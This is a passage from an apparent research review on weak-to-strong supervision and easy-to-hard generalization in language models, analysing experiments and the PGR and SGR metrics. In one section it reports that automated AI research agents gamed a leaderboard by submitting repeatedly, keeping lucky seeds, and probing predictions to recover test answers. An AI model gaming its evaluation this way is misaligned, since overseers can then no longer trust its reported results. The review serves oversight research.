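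The researchers also cut answers off after 256 tokens during testing, and many level-5 problems need longer solutions than that. The fine-tuned 14b Qwen3 model in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* used about 5,300 tokens per answer on MATH500, which includes easier problems. Under the 256-token limit, a model could improve just by learning to write shorter answers, and it could fail the hardest problems whatever it had trained on.

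### Human difficulty inside larger models

Kordi and colleagues argue that human difficulty is a poor guide for studying language models, but research on models' internal states can be used to argue against this. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from the model's activations before it starts to answer. For competition mathematics, where the difficulty scores came from students' success rates, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.82 to 0.88, and they tended to be more accurate for larger models. For GSM8K, where the scores came from models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best correlation was 0.58, and model size helped less.

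A model's activations clearly distinguish human-easy questions from human-hard ones, at least in competition mathematics. This counts against the idea that the two sets are no different to a model than two random samples. If training on easy problems improves performance on hard ones, the model may be generalizing from one kind of problem to another.

But the effect of size is small. By the researchers' fitted curve, a model ten times larger gets only about 10% closer to a perfect correlation on the competition problems. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models hardly differ from one another, except for the largest.

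| Qwen2.5 model | 1.5b | 3b | 7b | 14b | 32b | 72b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human difficulty | 0.851 | 0.841 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.880 |

There is no trend across the model sizes that Kordi and colleagues tested, and a single higher score at 72B is weak evidence that one begins at larger sizes.

The contrast between human and model difficulty could also have come from using a different dataset for each. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted both on the same competition problems, and the contrast remained. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. But a simple predictor based only on which words each problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of what the probes detect may be topic and vocabulary.

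The same study also supports Kordi and colleagues on one point. When a 20B model spent more effort on reasoning, it solved more problems, but the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. Human labels may therefore become a worse guide to which problems are hard for a model as it improves.

Neither probe study trained models on easy problems and tested them on hard ones, so the reply weakens one explanation of the flat share but does not show that the share is flat. A clear internal signal of difficulty could even make transfer worse, because a model that can tell easy questions from hard ones could learn to apply its training only to questions that look easy.

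## Weak-to-strong experiments: whether faulty labels change the trend

The studies of easy training use models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and most compare models whose sizes differ by no more than a factor of ten or so. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues cover a far wider range of sizes, but their student models learn from a small model's partly wrong labels. The trend in those experiments should also appear with correct easy labels if it comes from what larger models learned in pretraining. But it may instead come from how readily larger models copy mistakes, in which case it is little evidence about easy training, where the labels are correct.

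### Three tasks with three different trends

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The models share an architecture and pretraining data, so they differ mainly in scale, which spans seven orders of magnitude of compute.

The language tasks come from 22 public datasets on subjects like ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model has to name the best move in a puzzle from the website Lichess. In reward modelling, it has to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward when training chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to how people supervise models in practice.

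| Task | PGR | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

These trends depend partly on the baseline, because PGR measures gains from the supervisor's score, not from the student's score before training. In chess, zero-shot accuracy rises with model size, since the pretraining data included many games. Some large students scored lower after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than they had zero-shot, and PGR doesn't capture that loss.

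The baseline probably makes the trend on the language tasks look better than it is. The researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of them, using true labels. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest. On many of the tasks, prompting those models with five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Some of the rise in PGR may therefore reflect abilities that the largest models would have shown with almost any labels.

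The language models may also have seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in a small experiment with image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. One student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and a more capable student reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The more capable student had the lower PGR, 42% compared with 58%. Two students are too few to show a trend, but this result looks more like the chess result than the one on language tasks.

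### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor on all three tasks. On the language tasks, the decline was especially strong on questions that the supervisor had got wrong. We might have expected larger students to copy more of the supervisor's mistakes, since they have more capacity to learn the pattern behind them, and a student that fitted its labels perfectly would, with unlimited data, reproduce them all.

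Large students still copied some mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. To measure the effect, the researchers stopped training when accuracy on the true labels peaked, which requires having those labels. Compared with training to the end, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points in reward modelling. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that a strong student should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

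How much a student improves on its labels also depends on the kind of mistakes in them. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly and ended up hardly better. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student then did far better than its labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

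They also made copying trivial for the full language models by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, a training method designed to discourage copying, average PGR fell from around 80% to about 5%.

This experiment is the best reason to doubt that the upward trend on language tasks would continue. The trend seems to require mistakes that the student finds hard to predict. A small language model's mistakes may be like that, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models.

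### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training target for each question is the supervisor's label, expressed as a probability. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

Target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor puts an 80% probability on "yes" and the student's own answer is "no". If α is 0.75, the target probability of "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training strengthens the student's answer. If α is 0.5, the target is 0.4, which only slightly favors "no". The value of α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student has time to learn the task from the supervisor before its own answers carry much weight.

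With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The likely reason is that the method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, as it is when it is far more capable. A student that is barely more capable is wrong nearly as often as the supervisor, and the method then makes it more certain of its own mistakes.

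The confidence loss therefore makes the upward trend much steeper. But Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others, so part of the steeper trend may come from that choice. The method also moves the rounding cutoff until half of each batch counts as "yes", because half of the answers in these datasets are "yes". The researchers say this made little difference in most cases but a significant difference in a few.

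It also seems to depend on the task having only a few possible answers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) includes a version for open-ended chat, in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote replies to train a larger one. The scores are average win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Model family | 3b supervisor | Larger student before training | Trained on the supervisor's replies | With confidence loss |
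|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7b student) | 22.8 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3 (8b student) | 21.8 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |

The confidence loss helped a little, but the students still ended up about 10 points worse than they started. The Qwen student fell almost exactly to its supervisor's level. These students started as good chatbots, so they had more ability to lose than the pretrained models that Burns and colleagues used. Even so, a student 2.3 times the size of its supervisor can evidently copy it quite closely.

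### Training only on the easy examples

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy examples only, using correct labels instead of faulty ones. They ran three versions of this experiment, each defining difficulty differently.

The chess version measures a puzzle's difficulty by how well people do on it. Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, and gives both an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard and tried six cutoffs for easy ones, from 800 to 1300. They trained models on 50,000 puzzles from each set, except at the lowest cutoff, where only 25,000 were available. The jump from easy to hard is large. By the usual Elo formula, a player who solves half of the puzzles rated 1200 would solve about one in a hundred rated 2000.

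Easy training beat the zero-shot baseline on average across all test puzzles, even when the training puzzles were rated no higher than 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the easy-trained models did about as well as they had with no training, or slightly worse. The numerator of SGR is therefore zero or slightly negative, and so is SGR if training on hard puzzles helps at all. Burns and colleagues compared models of several sizes and describe the same general pattern for them, but they don't mention any trend with size.

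This result is much worse for easy training than the 70–100% that Hase and colleagues found on school and college questions. The jump in difficulty, the task, or both may explain the difference. Easy examples can train a model to answer science questions correctly using knowledge it already has, but finding the best move in a difficult position takes calculation that easy puzzles may not require.

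The second version uses model difficulty on the language tasks. The researchers trained models of many sizes on true labels and recorded which models answered each held-out question correctly. A question's difficulty is the smallest size at which that model and all larger ones answered it correctly. They then trained models on questions up to a given difficulty, keeping the number of questions fixed, and tested them on questions of every difficulty.

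Harder training questions generally gave higher accuracy. Small models, however, became less accurate once the training set included questions too hard for them to fit. If small models can't use hard examples and large ones can, hard labels should become more valuable as models grow. But Burns and colleagues note that large models trained on easy examples often perform well, so leaving out the hard ones may still reduce accuracy only slightly. The test set includes easy questions too, which probably makes that reduction look smaller than it would on hard questions alone.

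The third version gives the most encouraging result. GPT-4 compared pairs of questions and said which was easier, and the researchers turned its judgements into Elo scores. They trained models on the easiest 30% or 50% of the questions and tested them on hard ones. They describe the results as preliminary but very good, and report that accuracy rose more steeply with student size than when students were trained on weak labels.

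That is the clearest size trend in the appendix, but the difficulty scores behind it are questionable. GPT-4's ratings matched human difficulty levels fairly well in mathematics but poorly on some language tasks, where GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even though the extra context can make them easier for a small model. Burns and colleagues admit that the ratings could be mostly noise. If they are, the "easy" questions are close to a random sample, which is the problem Kordi and colleagues see in the science-exam results.

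None of these experiments provides SGR by model size. The chess experiment is the most relevant to supervision because its difficulty ratings come from people and its results on hard puzzles are reported separately. In that experiment, training on easy puzzles gave no benefit on hard ones.

### Random splits and easy-hard splits

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor trains on the same kind of question that it later labels. A person who can answer only easy questions but has to label hard ones is in a worse position. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations by splitting the same datasets either at random or into an easy half and a hard half. In the easy-hard split, the supervisor learns from correctly labelled easy questions and then labels the hard ones.

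Their own method replaces the single supervisor with up to five. Each new supervisor concentrates on the parts of answers that the previous ones got wrong, and a weighted vote decides the label. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 supervisor with 3 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. QuaRTz questions ask how one quantity affects another. Readers can calculate both PGR columns from the published accuracies, using the single supervisor's score as the baseline.

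| Dataset and split | Single supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR with combined supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.0 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 51% | 87% |
| ARC, easy-hard | 43.0 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 29% | 45% |
| QuaRTz, random | 81.3 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 49% | 91% |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 81.0 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 35% | 73% |

PGR is lower on the easy-hard split than on the random split in every comparison. Random splits therefore probably overestimate the PGR to expect when people label questions beyond their own ability.

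Agrawal and colleagues also report the 7b model's scores with no training and after training on only the labelled easy questions, which allows a direct comparison between faulty hard labels and correct easy ones. On ARC, the model scored 34.0% without training and 45.4% after easy training, an SGR of 66%. On QuaRTz, it scored 56.1% and 82.5%, an SGR of 84%. Both untrained scores are close to guessing, so much of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

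The students in the table trained on the same easy questions plus the single supervisor's labels for the hard ones. Compared with training on the easy questions alone, these extra labels made no difference on ARC and added 0.8 points on QuaRTz. Labels from the combined supervisors added 1.3 points on ARC and 3.2 on QuaRTz. Almost all of the single-supervisor students' performance could therefore have come from the correct labels for the easy questions.

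For a trend with size, Agrawal and colleagues used the older Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This time the students trained only on the supervisor's labels. The table shows what happens on QuaRTz when the supervisor has 410 million parameters and the student grows. (The supervisor's score varies a little because the researchers repeated the runs.)

| Split and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Points below ceiling |
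|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1b | 59.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 | −75% | 7.1 |
| Random, 1.4b | 59.7 | 56.3 | 68.8 | −36% | 12.5 |
| Random, 2.8b | 58.3 | 55.7 | 73.4 | −17% | 17.6 |
| Easy-hard, 1b | 51.1 | 50.7 | 55.9 | −7% | 5.2 |
| Easy-hard, 1.4b | 51.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 18% | 11.7 |
| Easy-hard, 2.8b | 51.0 | 54.5 | 70.2 | 18% | 15.7 |

PGR rises with model size on both splits. On the random split, the students' accuracy doesn't improve at all. PGR rises there only because the ceiling does, which makes the students' unchanged shortfall against their weak supervisor a smaller fraction of a larger gap. On the easy-hard split, the students improve somewhat with size, but the ceiling rises almost four times as fast.

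The higher PGR on the easy-hard split also means little. On both splits, the students' accuracy was within about 3 points of that of their training labels, which were roughly 56% accurate on the random split and 53% on the easy-hard split. QuaRTz questions have two options, so these labels were only slightly better than guessing. On ARC's hard questions, even the Pythia models trained on true labels scored at most 27%, and guessing would score 25%, so those results can't show a trend.

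As in the fine-tuning studies, parameter count predicted ability poorly. In a separate test on science questions, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters had a much higher ceiling than a GPT-2 model of similar size, and recovered less of the gap.

### When the supervisor is closer to the student

If the supervisor stays the same, making the student larger also increases the difference in size between them. The decline in chess could therefore come from that difference rather than from the student's size itself.

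Burns and colleagues tested this with bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one. The smallest chess model labelled puzzles for an intermediate model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one, with two intermediate sizes between the smallest model and the largest. The accuracy of the larger students had levelled off when the smallest model supervised them directly, but it kept rising with bootstrapping, and PGR improved most for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where PGR hadn't fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

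The chat experiments in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* support the same conclusion. The paper's method compares a small model before and after learning human preferences, and generates replies from the words that became more likely. Training on these replies raised the 7b Qwen student's average win rate from 35.2 to 52.7. Students improved more when the supervisor was closer to them in size, so a 7b student gained more from another 7b model than from a 1.5b one.

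They also report that larger students gain more, based on a bigger improvement from 3b to 7b than from 1.5b to 3b. But the 7b student also had a larger supervisor, and a better supervisor could account for the difference. Comparing 3b and 7b students that learned from the same 1.5b supervisor would be a fairer test. The scores are also win rates with no ceiling for comparison, so even a clear trend in them wouldn't be a trend in PGR.

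Theory suggests that large gains also require the teacher to make avoidable mistakes, which the student can then remove. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simple kind of regression to study when a student's error falls faster with more data than its teacher's does. They proved that this can't happen if the teacher is optimally tuned, but is always possible with a suitable student if the teacher is poorly tuned and most of its error comes from fitting the noise in its training data. It is unclear how far this applies to language models or to people.

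### From a small Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate this research by having nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The experiment produced a PGR close to 100%, but also a warning about scale. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. This is close to the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of about 10%.

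Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The AI agents reached 97% in five days and cost about $18,000.

That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time. Some trained many models with different random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports that the best method did well on tasks it wasn't developed for, with a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method reached 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in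 programming, where it relied on much weaker zero-shot predictions from the student.

Wen and colleagues then tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data. This method had reached 78% with the small models. It has four steps.

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor's label is for each example, partly from how confident each model is and whether they agree.
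3. Combine the label and the student's opinion into a corrected probability.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then repeat the correction with the trained student's predictions.

On Sonnet 4, the best version of this improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the untrained model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they had it answer "A" or "B" immediately, without reasoning first. They add that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

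The result shows that a method that relies on the student's own judgement won't necessarily work better with a more capable student. The confidence loss has the same weakness. The result doesn't show that PGR falls with scale, because the data and the training system changed along with the model, the researchers tried only one method, and a gain in points isn't a PGR.

### What applies to correct easy labels

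The rise on language tasks has at least two causes, and only one applies to training on easy problems. Larger students copied fewer of the labels' mistakes, an advantage that doesn't matter when the labels are correct. They also knew more to begin with, so almost any reasonable labels would bring out better answers. This should make easy-trained models more accurate too, as it seems to have done in the experiment with GPT-4's difficulty ratings. But it also makes hard-trained models more accurate, so it gives no particular reason to expect SGR to rise with model size.

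The decline in chess seems to come mostly from faulty labels. Models trained on a weak supervisor's labels stopped improving with size, and some fell below their zero-shot score. Models trained on easy puzzles stayed close to their zero-shot score on hard puzzles, and in chess that score generally improves with size. Training on easy puzzles would therefore avoid most of the decline but add little to performance on the hard ones.

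Reward modelling is the most worrying case, since copied mistakes explain only a small part of the low PGR. Stopping training at the ideal moment added about 5 points and left most of the gap. Burns and colleagues gained 10 to 20 points by first training the student to write the replies in the dataset, without telling it which ones people preferred. They take this as a sign that the task hadn't been prominent enough in what the model had learned. If so, correct labels for easy comparisons might not help much either, but nobody in these studies tried them.

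One of Burns and colleagues' unsuccessful methods is relevant to the choice between the two kinds of label. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident, which made the training set cleaner and presumably easier, but also much smaller. This helped when the supervisor's labels were only around 60% accurate. When accuracy reached 70% to 80%, students did at least as well with all of the labels, including the wrong ones.

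## Whether the recovered share is a sound measure as models improve

Some of the disagreement between these views comes from different measures of success. Hase and colleagues rely on SGR, which works well when training on hard problems helps a lot. But newer models often gain little from a handful of labelled examples, and SGR can then change sharply for reasons unrelated to how well they generalize from easy problems to hard ones.

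### When the supervision gap is small

The table keeps the remaining gap at half a point and shrinks the supervision gap.

| Supervision gap | SGR with a remaining gap of 0.5 points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose a model scores 75% with no examples, 80% after hard training and 79.5% after easy training. Its SGR is 90%. If a later version scores 79% with no examples but still scores 80% and 79.5% after training, its SGR is 50%. The gap between hard and easy training is half a percentage point in both cases, so the SGR fell only because accuracy with no examples rose.

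In the control experiment with trivial questions, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples raised Llama-2-70b's StrategyQA score by 6.6 points and hard examples raised it by 0.1 points, which gives an SGR of 6,600%.

PGR has the same problem. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, trained Llama-2-70b on a small model's solutions to MATH problems. The student scored 10.0% and its supervisor 11.6%, a difference of eight questions out of 500, and the PGR was −26%. They decided that the variation in PGR between supervisors was not informative, and reported plain accuracy in their main results.

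The ratio is most misleading when hard training lowers the model's score. If a model scores 90% with no examples, 89% after hard training and 88% after easy training, its SGR is 200%, even though easy training lowered the score by twice as much as hard training. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak supervisor beats the ceiling. SGR should likewise be treated as invalid when the zero-shot model beats the hard-trained one.

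### Why larger and newer models gain less from examples

The first reason is that newer models answer better than older ones without any examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples helped older or weaker models, including Llama-2-7b and Llama-3.2-1b. For most of the newer ones, even Qwen2.5-1.5b, they made no difference or lowered accuracy. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm, which suggests that the newer models made little use of them. With prompting on these tests, such models have a supervision gap of about zero, and a recent 1.5b model can have almost no gap while an older 7b model still has one.

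The second reason is instruction tuning, which already teaches a model much of what the examples taught Llama-2, such as how to lay out an answer. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports that eight examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b on multilingual grade-school mathematics by only 0.8 points, and that other models often did worse with examples than without. The examples added more than 5 points when the problems contained irrelevant information, so a supervision gap can reappear on a trickier version of the same test. Instruction tuning may also explain why no training bin helped much on ARC in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*.

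The developer's training can improve a model far more than any examples added later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro with five examples in the prompt. The finished model scored 87.5% at its highest reasoning effort, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some of that 14-point gain comes from reasoning at length. Still, an experiment that starts from the finished model measures only what labels can add after the developer's training has provided most of the benefit.

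The third reason is that scores on the tests are approaching the maximum. The table compares Llama-2-70b's accuracy when given examples in the prompt, reported by Hase and colleagues in 2024, to scores from 2026. The 2026 GSM8K score comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and the other 2026 scores from *No Second Run*. All of the models had only been pretrained.

| Test | Llama-2-70b | Model from 2026 | Score |
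|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.8 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 98.3 (Easy part), 97.0 (Challenge part) |
| GSM8K | 56.2 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.0 |
| MMLU | 56.8 (five science and mathematics subjects) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.1 (MMLU-Redux, a corrected version) |

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that several frontier models have passed 90% on the full MMLU. Human experts would score an estimated 89.8%. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU scores.

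A model that scores 97% with no examples can gain at most 3 points from training. On the 1,588 hard ARC questions that Hase and colleagues used, 3 points is 48 questions, so an SGR of 100% and one of 80% differ by only about ten questions. Other benchmarks have a similar problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score anyone has reached. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

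The supervision gap also vanishes for very small models. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), three models with 135 to 362 million parameters scored between 23% and 27% on ARC and MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, with or without ten examples. A test can therefore measure SGR only for models that can learn from the examples but don't already do well without them. Researchers can use harder questions as models improve, but then the trend compares small and large models on different tests.

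### How a weak baseline raises the share

A zero-shot score that is too low has the opposite effect. It adds the same number of points to the numerator and the denominator, which raises any share below 100%.

The clearest case is GSM8K, where Hase and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 4.8% for Llama-2-70b overall and 4.4% on the easy problems alone. With easy examples in the prompt, the same model solved nearly three times as large a share of the easy problems as of the hard ones. If the zero-shot score reflected mathematical ability, it should also have been much higher on the easy problems. The prompt may partly explain the low scores, since it showed the model a template with placeholders such as "step one" in place of actual solution steps.

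With other prompts, Yang and colleagues got higher scores from the same model: 12.4% with a plain question and 18.4% after adding "Let's think step by step". Those figures cover all of GSM8K, and the score on hard problems would probably be about half as high, as it is for the easy-trained model. A baseline of around 9.5% on the hard problems would lower the SGR from about 80% to 76%, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the high share. A model that could already solve 18.4% of the hard problems with no examples would have an SGR of only 54%, even though the remaining gap is 4.5 points in every case.

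The baseline can be off by much more than that. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) raised the zero-shot accuracy of an earlier OpenAI model on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% with the same step-by-step sentence. Cheng and colleagues found that common scoring programs take the last number in the output as the answer, even when the model boxed its answer earlier. After they fixed this, zero-shot prompting went from scoring worse than prompting with examples to scoring better.

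Recent evaluations still have such problems. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8b scored 40.4% on ARC-Challenge without examples and 50.8% with worked examples. It reports a zero-shot score of 38.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas *No Second Run* reports 83.7% for the pretrained version of that model. The low scores almost certainly come from the prompt or the scoring, because these models can answer far more science questions than that. If so, Qwen3-8b gained 10 points mostly because the examples helped it give answers the scoring program could read, which would push its SGR towards 100%.

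This error can distort the trend because it can change with model size. If small models have trouble with the answer format and large ones don't, the recovered share is inflated only for the small models, so it will seem to fall as models get larger.

A fairer baseline would give the model trivial questions in the right format, like the ones about soap and cheese that Hase and colleagues used as a control, but it would shrink the supervision gap so much that the SGR becomes useless. For Llama-2-70b, the SGR would change from 108% to 144% on MMLU and from 6,600% to −51% on StrategyQA, even though easy examples gave the best score on both tests.

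### Leaked test questions

If the pretraining data included test questions and their answers, the effect on SGR depends on when the model recalls them. Suppose the model has memorized a fifth of the hard test questions, and that these are otherwise of average difficulty.

| | Unsupervised | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 50 | 56 | 60 | 60% | 4.0 |
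| Recalled in all three conditions | 60 | 64.8 | 68 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Recalled only after seeing examples | 50 | 64.8 | 68 | 82% | 3.2 |

In the second row, the memorized questions cancel out and SGR stays the same. In the third row, the examples lead the model to give the answers it memorized, and SGR moves towards 100%. This may have happened with Qwen-72B on StrategyQA.

A leak of this kind could make a falling trend look flat. Suppose a small model has memorized nothing and has an SGR of 82%, while a large model would have an SGR of 60% on new questions. If the large model recalls a fifth of the test once it sees examples, its SGR also comes out at 82%. Memorizing part of the test also shrinks the remaining gap.

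Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with questions that are private or were written after the models' training data was collected. This would keep test questions out of the training data, but it wouldn't stop scores from nearing the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

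### How many questions a trend would take

With a supervision gap of 5 points, a fall in SGR from 100% to 80% means that the remaining gap grows from zero to 1 point. To detect that, an experimenter compares the easy-trained and hard-trained models on the same questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to measure the gap. If these make up 10% of the test, a 1-point gap means that only the hard-trained model is right on 5.5% of all questions, and only the easy-trained model is right on 4.5%.

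For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of questions in disagreement / (gap)² = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800

The two models would disagree on about 60 of the 603 college questions from MMLU, and a 1-point gap would mean a split of around 33 to 27. A fair coin tossed 60 times splits at least that unevenly about half the time. With 603 questions, an experimenter could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.6 points or more, equivalent to a fall in SGR from 100% to 28% or lower.

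The number needed rises quickly as the supervision gap shrinks, as the table shows for the same fall from 100% to 80%.

| Supervision gap | Remaining gap at 80% | Questions needed per model size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 7,800 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 49,000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 196,000 |

Near the ceiling, the two models disagree less often, which reduces the number of questions needed. If they disagree on just 2% of questions, the figure in the last row drops to about 39,000, but MMLU has only 14,042 test questions across all subjects and levels.

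These numbers are also optimistic because they only cover testing whether one model's remaining gap differs from zero. Showing that the gap differs between two model sizes takes about twice as many questions at each size because both gaps are uncertain, or somewhat fewer if the errors partly cancel. The calculation also leaves out the random variation from choosing ten training examples, which only repeated runs can average out. Larger tests would have another benefit, since Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

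### Alternatives to the share

The remaining gap in points is the simplest alternative. It doesn't use the zero-shot score, so a bad baseline prompt can't distort it, and it doesn't become unstable when the supervision gap is small. Its weakness is that it shrinks as scores approach 100%, where each point matters more. A one-point gain removes a third of the errors at 97% accuracy but only about 2% of them at 55%.

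An error ratio corrects for that. It divides the easy-trained model's error rate by the hard-trained model's, so 1 means the two are equally accurate and 2 means the easy-trained model makes twice as many errors. In weak-to-strong research, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines a similar ratio alongside PGR. This ratio compares a strong model trained on a few correct labels with one trained on a weak supervisor's labels, and counts only errors that a perfect model would avoid.

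Mistakes in a test's answer key can distort the error ratio. If an easy-trained model scores 95% and a hard-trained one 96%, the error ratio is 1.25. But if 2% of the answer key is wrong and both models lose those points, their real error rates are 3% and 2%, a ratio of 1.5. The error ratio therefore also has a small-denominator problem when scores are near 100%.

The table applies the three measures to the prompting results of Hase and colleagues for Llama-2-70b.

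| Hard test questions | SGR | Remaining gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | 96% | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| ARC, by question length | 67% | 2.3 | 1.22 |
| GSM8K, by reasoning steps | 79% | 4.5 | 1.06 |
| StrategyQA, by model difficulty | 70% | 17.0 | 2.04 |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same SGR, but easy training falls short of hard training by seven times as many points in the fourth row as in the second.

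For a developer deciding which data to buy, the most useful measure would be an exchange rate, the number of easy examples that improve accuracy on hard problems as much as one hard example does. If 240 easy examples do as much as 160 hard ones, the rate is 1.5, and easy data is the better buy whenever a hard example costs more than 1.5 times as much as an easy one. In the budget experiment by Hase and colleagues, two easy examples usually beat one hard one, so the rate was usually below two. If accuracy levels off lower with easy data than with hard data, there is no exchange rate, because no amount of easy data makes up the difference. Measuring how the rate changes with model size would require varying the amount of training data at every size, not only at 70b.

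### Which conclusions change

The result for Llama-2 on MMLU is flat by either measure. Across the three model sizes, SGR varies between 75% and 110%, while the error ratio stays between 0.99 and 1.01. The trend looks flatter by error ratio, but both measures use the same 603 questions, so the error ratio is no better at ruling out a moderate change.

The Qwen3 models in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* are different. From 4B to 14B, the benefit of Countdown training on AIME stayed at about half that of mathematics training, but the error ratio rose from 1.14 to 1.71. On MATH500, the share fell only slightly, while the error ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.73. Although Countdown isn't a set of easy mathematics problems, the comparison shows that the share can stay nearly flat while the loss grows.

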